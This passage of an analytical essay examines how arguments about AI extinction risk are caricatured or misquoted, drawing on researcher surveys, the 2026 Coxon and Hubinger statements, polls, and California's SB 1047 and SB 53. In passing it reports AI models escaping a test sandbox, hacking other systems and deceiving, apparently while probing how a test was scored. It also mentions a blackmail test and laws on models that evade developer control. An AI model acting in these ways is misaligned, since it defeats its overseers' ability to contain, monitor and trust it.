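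Ridicule is easy to document. By 2021, Roman Yampolskiy had collected "AI weenies" and similar insults. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared asking him about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The comparison is a fair objection to relying on Coxon's testimony, since Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and not on safety. It doesn't apply to Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and agreed with Coxon. Delangue later offered to help with the solutions that Anthropic's chief executive had proposed.

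None of this shows that ridicule kept anyone out of safety research. Showing that would require comparing the careers of researchers who took up the subject with those of similar researchers who didn't. The closest thing to a measurement is Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Only 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Few respondents, then, held the subject in contempt, but people who do are less likely to answer a survey about it.

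### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 percent replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

The survey asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. These included scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people, and coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

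| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it a fair amount or well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field wrongly states in the abstract that only 21 percent of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew the concept fairly well or well, and another 16 percent knew a little about it. Anyone relying on the abstract would conclude that four in five experts had never heard of one of the main arguments about AI catastrophe.

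Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements. Although the paper's title mentions p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, Field didn't ask for one. Of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

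The overall relationship is weak, even though these gaps look large. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Safety researchers, who made up about 9 percent of respondents, could account for most of that correlation. They rated the statement about 1.4 standard deviations lower than everyone else. If they also knew the concept 1.5 standard deviations better, those two differences would give a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity made no difference to anybody else. Worry may also lead to familiarity, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it.

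Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, and that one reason is the "cartoonish" version in public debate. The survey had no question about where respondents got their ideas, so it can't test this. Some written answers mention the cartoonish version. One respondent, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. That respondent recognized the caricature, which doesn't show that it misled them.

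People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63 percent of respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51 percent agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. And 43 percent thought catastrophic risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned. Their view is milder than the word "denial" suggests.

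### Giving researchers a better version

If researchers reject the argument because they know only a caricature, a better version should change some minds. Field tested this by giving each participant one of four short passages. Three were warnings by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article about AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. One participant complained that a passage contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

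Conversation may be a better way to influence researchers' beliefs. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked for their reactions to the alignment problem and to the argument that AI systems would have instrumental reasons to seek power. Five to six months later, 51 percent reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

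That figure is high for a single interview, but it is self-reported, there was no comparison group, and "a lasting effect" could be in either direction. The interviews also may not have worked by correcting a caricature. Gates found that most interviewees hadn't thought much about the next fifty years or heard of AI alignment, so they needed an introduction to the argument more than a correction of it. According to Field, Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical writing. A technically accurate essay could therefore fail to persuade them for reasons unrelated to caricatures such as *The Terminator*.

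### Coxon and Hubinger

Coxon's resignation on September 8 put researchers' own words in front of an enormous audience. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) carefully describes his claims. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also said private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

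Coxon's argument about incentives is fairly specific, but he said much less about how AI would kill people. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called his post "vague, with no proof" and complained that it gave regulators no examples to act on. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) agreed that nobody could validate such warnings, but said it was reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Fortune's complaint is fair if Coxon is asking readers to take his word for the danger, but it doesn't mean that no detailed argument exists, since Joseph Carlsmith and others had published theirs years earlier.

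In a later BBC interview, Coxon attached a condition. The News International reports that he said failing to slow AI development soon would carry "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term. He added that a slowdown would work only if it included China.

Hubinger replied to Coxon's post the next day, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) included his easily omitted qualification that he considered the risk from existing models "low". He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

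Stanciuc's retelling is careful, but it drops "yet" and "clearly" from Hubinger's statement. Stanciuc writes that Anthropic has no plan and is "not on a path to finding one", which presents Hubinger's doubt about whether Anthropic would succeed as a firm conclusion.

A headline by the computer scientist Cal Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, made a much greater change by turning an estimate into a threat. Someone who makes a threat says what they intend to do, whereas Hubinger was describing something he works to prevent. A critic could still accuse a company of recklessly endangering everyone if it keeps building what its own staff consider potentially deadly, and Hubinger's words give that accusation some support.

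### Gaffe or marketing

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people widely took Hubinger's post for either a communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", PinkNews reports. Elon Musk, who had himself put the risk as high as 20 percent, called the episode a "psy op" in a post quoted in Ough's *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026).

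The two readings conflict, because a gaffe is accidental and marketing is deliberate, but they share the assumption that Hubinger's statement needs a special explanation. Axios points out that the statement was nothing new. Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and Dario Amodei had given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure covers more than extinction, so it doesn't belong in a list of extinction estimates, but the other estimates are enough to support the point.

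Axios offers a better explanation for the shock at researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Inside an AI company, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but to outsiders it sounds like the result of a safety inspection. A newspaper can therefore mislead its readers even when it quotes a researcher exactly.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board that same week. Axios quotes him as saying that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if that happens, "most people could die". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the warning about deaths without its condition. The condition matters because it identifies what would have to go differently for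 people to survive. Chivers wasn't refuting Christiano, so the omission isn't a straw man, but a skeptic who relied on the article could easily produce one. But the article doesn't exaggerate how worried Christiano is. It also quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### Attention and caution

Dramatic claims attract attention. Coxon's post had more than 70 million views within about a day, according to a PBS report carried by the Minnesota broadcaster TPT. But drama alone doesn't explain its success. According to another article in Fortune (2026), Coxon's was at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from leading AI companies since 2023, and one difference was that Hubinger and other serving staff backed him publicly. Attention also isn't obviously a reward for someone who says he is leaving the industry.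 Evidence for this route would be researchers who make stronger claims in public than in private because strong claims spread.

Coxon alleged the reverse, writing in a thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that nobody can independently verify this. Axios partly corroborates it, saying that its reporters had talked with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked". But reporters don't choose their sources at random, and wanting to sound sensible isn't quite the same as fearing misquotation. Stuart Armstrong's 2015 list of myths is clearer evidence that misleading quotations bother researchers, though he responded by writing more rather than keeping quiet.

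Surveys offer a rough check on whether publicity inflates what researchers say or caution deflates it, because respondents get no headlines for their answers. Many respondents in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Hubinger's estimate is close to that but more alarming, because it covers only extinction and only the next decade.

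After Coxon and Hubinger spoke, others did too. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". Researchers may have been holding back until someone else went first, or they may have become more worried that summer. The evidence fits both explanations equally well.

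### When AI itself changes

The rival explanation is that researchers changed their views because AI systems improved. Axios describes large advances within a single year in AI systems' ability to work unsupervised, hack, and speed up AI research. In *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano attributed his change of mind to recent progress.

The order of events also supports this explanation, because several insiders spoke out before Coxon did. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. According to Fortune, the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs "absurd" given the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs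 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's Aidan Clark wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast and that he wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

For these people the rival explanation is probably right. They work with the newest models, and at least Christiano had known the technical arguments for years, so he was not relying on a caricature of them. It is less clear what influenced researchers elsewhere, who resemble the people Field and Gates questioned. On November 7, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That figure combines support for two quite different policies.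 It also doesn't show how likely the respondents think extinction is, since a researcher could want a slowdown because of hacking or unemployment.

New models and the publicity in September could both have contributed to that majority. Asking the same 111 people Field's questions again would help separate the effect of better understanding from other causes. If they had become more worried but knew no more about instrumental convergence, a better grasp of that argument couldn't be the reason.

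## Effects on public opinion and law

AI researchers can look up what Joseph Carlsmith or Nick Bostrom wrote, but few voters will, so voters have little chance of noticing when someone misstates the argument. The harm this does depends partly on whether straw men persuade people.

### Do straw men persuade?

*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) summarizes one of the first experiments on the effects of straw manning, by Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009). Participants read statements by two fictitious candidates for public office and said which they preferred. In some versions, one candidate attacked a straw man. Some participants believed the election was in their own state, and others believed it was in a distant one. Overall, the straw man made no difference. It helped the candidate who used it when participants thought the election was distant, but not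 when they thought it was local. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. Bizer and his colleagues concluded that straw men appeal most to people who aren't reading carefully.

*What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) reports three experiments in French on how wording affects the acceptability of a straw man. People found it more acceptable when it attacked the speaker's reason instead of the conclusion, and when it echoed something the speaker had said outright instead of something implied. They found it less acceptable when the critic introduced it with *puisque* ("since"), which signals that the critic is attributing a view to someone else.

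Some common distortions of the argument about AI take the more acceptable form. Yann LeCun and Tony Zador, for example, wrote an article attacking a mistaken reason for expecting a takeover, and the belief that AI must be conscious to be dangerous resembles language that researchers do use. But an acceptable straw man may still not be persuasive. According to Younis, people agreed less with the straw men in Schumann's studies than with comparable fair replies.

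In each of Younis's three experiments, 200 participants read short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated them accurately, misstated them or ignored them, and then argued for the other charity, using the same argument in every version. On seven-point scales, participants rated B 0.39 points lower for trustworthiness and 0.74 points lower for reasonableness when B misstated A's arguments than when B restated them accurately. Misstating them had no significant effect on how persuasive participants found B or on which charity they would choose.

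Restating A's arguments accurately didn't help B either, compared with ignoring them. This counts slightly against Daniel Dennett's first rule, but B never went on to rebut A, and the rule is mainly about winning over the opponent rather than onlookers.

Younis's participants could read the original argument just above the critic's reply, and people in a preliminary test rated the misstatements as inaccurate. Readers of an opinion piece about AI usually see only the critic's version of an argument. The experiments don't show that a critic loses trust when readers can't compare that version with the original.

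### Testing messages about AI risk

An accurate argument may not persuade many people. In an informal test, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans gave their p(doom), read one of eleven arguments and then gave it again. In the main round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and the rest didn't change it. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it. Participants rated a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven.

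The appeal to expert opinion, which the slogan about half of AI researchers also relies on, did worst at raising estimates. The argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 percent, but the participants' median estimate was already 11 percent, and a commenter suggested that the experts' figure may have pulled them down. If so, an exaggerated figure would have worked better than an accurate one.

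*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages on six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans repeatedly saw four of the messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The abstract says that existential risk came last "across all demographics", but the results section says it was worst or second-worst for *most* groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Because respondents had to choose, a message could also come last even if everyone believed it. The ranking is useful for mobilizing the public, which is the paper's aim, but it doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind about extinction.

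A real incident seems to have persuaded people better than warnings did. In July 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages citing warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the warnings were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

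Participants also began to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*. Engagious had acknowledged in the August script that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, so it may have prompted these references. The script summarizes the incident as a model "escaping its 'sandbox,' hacking others, and engaging in deception". This is broadly accurate but omits METR's finding that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Without that explanation, listeners can easily supply a motive from a film. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so the comparison between July and August is suggestive at best.

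*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the largest shift, among 89 people who chose to attend a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50 to 70 percent. Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates, while self-described experts did not. This was also the least typical audience, since its median estimate was already 50 percent before the talk. The survey had no comparison group of people who had not attended.

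### What agreement in a poll means

Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted September 13–15, 2026, during that month's dispute over motives. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent moderate.

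Those answers add up to 63 percent. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described them as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) as terror. But people who call a risk moderate haven't said they are terrified, and without them the total is 37 percent.

Even the people who chose "almost certain" may have had very different disasters in mind. One might have imagined an AI that hates people, another a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, and a third the power-seeking systems Carlsmith describes.

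A poll published two weeks later suggests that many people have something other than Carlsmith's argument in mind. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Because 73 and 52 percent add up to 125 percent, at least about a quarter of adults must have been worried about human survival and more worried about human misuse than about autonomous agents.

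People who worry more about the misuse of AI may also fear the AI itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This worry is closer to the technical argument, although it leaves open why the models would do so.

Many people also believe that AI is dangerous without knowing some of the evidence for it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer its ability to act against being shut down. The institute campaigns on these risks and wrote the questions, but its own figures suggest that public concern doesn't depend on a good understanding of its arguments.

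Voters can also worry about AI without making it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) combines the two answers, but its headline goes too far, because a voter who ranks rent and health care first may still care about extinction. If the low priority means that voters pay little attention to the details, though, they resemble the participants in Bizer's experiment on whom the straw man worked, who thought the election was far away.

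Political identity may increasingly affect whether people worry about AI catastrophe. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 percent of liberals in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups have heard much the same distortions, so caricature alone is a poor explanation for the gap. Attitudes to policy are less divided. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) found negligible differences between the parties. For most policies, voters chose between the policy and the strongest objection to it, and they preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban.

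Support for safeguards may not depend on the argument about catastrophe. In its July groups, Engagious found that people supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A bill can therefore be popular even if its supporters disagree about its purpose.

### A quotation in the European Parliament

A distorted claim changes a law only if lawmakers would have written or voted for something different without it. It's much easier to show that people made the claim while lawmakers were working on the law.

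In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament. The quotation was accurate, but the statement includes no probability or explanation of how extinction would happen, so the Parliament heard the conclusion without an argument for it.

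Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, cite von der Leyen's speech as a sign that the catastrophic narrative is "materializing in policy decisions". But a quotation in a speech is not a policy decision, and the Commission had already proposed the European Union's AI Act in 2021. The Parliament had adopted its position on the bill three months before the speech. Their other European example is the Commission's 2024 appointment of Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is better evidence of influence because it gave him a role in writing rules.

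Bareis and colleagues are plainly mistaken when they say that the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped bring the "AI X-risk agenda" into the center of American policymaking. Andreessen wrote an essay arguing against that agenda.

### SB 1047 and its critics

California's SB 1047 is a better test because anyone can compare the claims about it with its text. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The final version covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a biological weapon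 and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

In June 2024 the startup investor Y Combinator published a letter warning that under California's SB 1047, developers could go to jail merely for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill then required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. The letter attacked a straw man because its objection depended on replacing lying with a failure to foresee misuse.

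The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a different objection in Fortune that August, arguing that a mandatory "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on openly released models, because those models might disappear. By then Wiener had limited the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's own control, which excluded copies on other people's computers. A better objection is that the bill still required the original developer to take reasonable care that modified versions wouldn't cause critical harm, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on retraining. Because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, a cautious company might have stopped releasing its largest models.

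Li also argued that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when others misused it, and that budding coders couldn't predict every use. The bill would not have covered budding coders, because they don't spend $100 million on training a model. For a developer to be liable for misuse, the state would have had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's requirements. Li was right that a developer could share responsibility for what someone else did, but by leaving out the conditions she made a limited liability seem general.

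Wiener made the bill sound milder than it was. He said it asked the largest companies only to do the safety testing they had already promised. That was roughly true of the testing, but the promises had been voluntary. The bill also added yearly outside audits and penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for repeat violations. It required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. That is a judgment about how much regulation AI needs, so it can't be checked against the bill's text, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the bill did very little.

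Bareis and colleagues object that SB 1047 made companies responsible for harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". That was a fair description of the bill's computing threshold in 2024, but it was outdated by 2025, when companies began training models above the threshold. The objection is also weaker than it sounds, because a law passed only after a dangerous model exists may come too late to affect how its developer tests it.

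### Did the distortions change the bill?

The claim that California's SB 1047 would send AI developers to jail probably changed the bill. In August 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, its sponsor, replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with a civil one, and his office's announcement complained that opponents had misrepresented the provision. This is unusually direct evidence that a distorted argument affected legislation, because the sponsor himself linked the change to the distortion. But Wiener had a reason to blame his critics, and he made other changes at the same time in response to more accurate criticism, including detailed requests from Anthropic. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, so the change never became law.

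There is less evidence that distortion caused the veto. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He did not repeat the claims about jail or kill switches. Earlier that month, however, he had worried in public about a chilling effect on open-source developers. He may have had in mind Li's mistaken version of that worry, the better version, or the opposition of large companies in his state.

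In 2025 Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The table compares the two.

| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties limited to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
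| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing costs, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept most of the disclosure rules and dropped the shutdown requirement and the duty of care, the two provisions that opponents had misdescribed most. The distortions may have had a lasting effect, but lawmakers might well have dropped the same provisions if every critic had described them correctly. Companies had good reasons of their own to dislike liability, and an expert group that Newsom set up after the veto, which Li helped lead, had recommended transparency.

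The worry about losing control of AI survived too. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for. It also requires companies to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception substantially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Headlines about Anthropic's blackmail test left out this distinction between behavior inside and outside such tests.

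### Amodei's plan in November 2026

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposes much more than either California bill. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

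Calling Amodei's plan a ban on AI development is a straw man, because he opposes a general pause and the wait of 60 to 90 days is temporary. A critic could fairly say that the plan lets the government ban particular training runs, and could reasonably ask who would decide and on what evidence. The difference matters politically. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. People in the larger group might support the plan's terms but reject it if they were told it was a ban.

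Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. This isn't a straw man, because it's a claim about whom the rules would benefit and doesn't misstate their content. Parts of the plan make the claim plausible. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and a government that can block training could protect the companies it knows best. The waiting period weakens the claim, since it would hold back whoever is ahead and give rivals time to catch up. The label alone doesn't identify anything for lawmakers to amend. To support the charge, Sacks would have to specify which provisions would exclude competitors, and a supporter of the plan could then propose changing them.

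Congress has not had to choose between the plan and these descriptions of it, so it's too early to say that either has changed a law.

### When every AI is "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new name doesn't by itself extend any law to new systems. But it affects public arguments about AI catastrophe, where "superintelligence" already meant AI far more capable than people.

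Under the order, an official can truthfully say that millions of Americans use super intelligence safely every day. To a listener who doesn't know that the word's meaning has changed, this sounds like a reply to Bostrom, but he never claimed that software such as a spam filter would escape human control. The statement isn't a straw man if the official didn't mean to refute anyone, but a skeptic who used it against Bostrom would be attacking one. Alarmed writers could exploit the same ambiguity by quoting the government as admitting that superintelligence already exists.

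The confusion has reached the news. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in its headline that they had agreed on "human control of military SI". Bessent was describing a rule for any military AI, including software armies already use, but a reader who knows only the older meaning of "SI" would think the two countries had settled how to control machines far cleverer than people.

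If pollsters now ask whether "super intelligence" threatens humanity, some people will picture a chatbot and others a machine that outthinks everyone. A pollster could measure the effect of the name by asking half a sample about "AI" and the other half about "super intelligence". Until someone does, nobody can tell whether the new name makes the public more frightened of today's software or less frightened of what Bostrom described.
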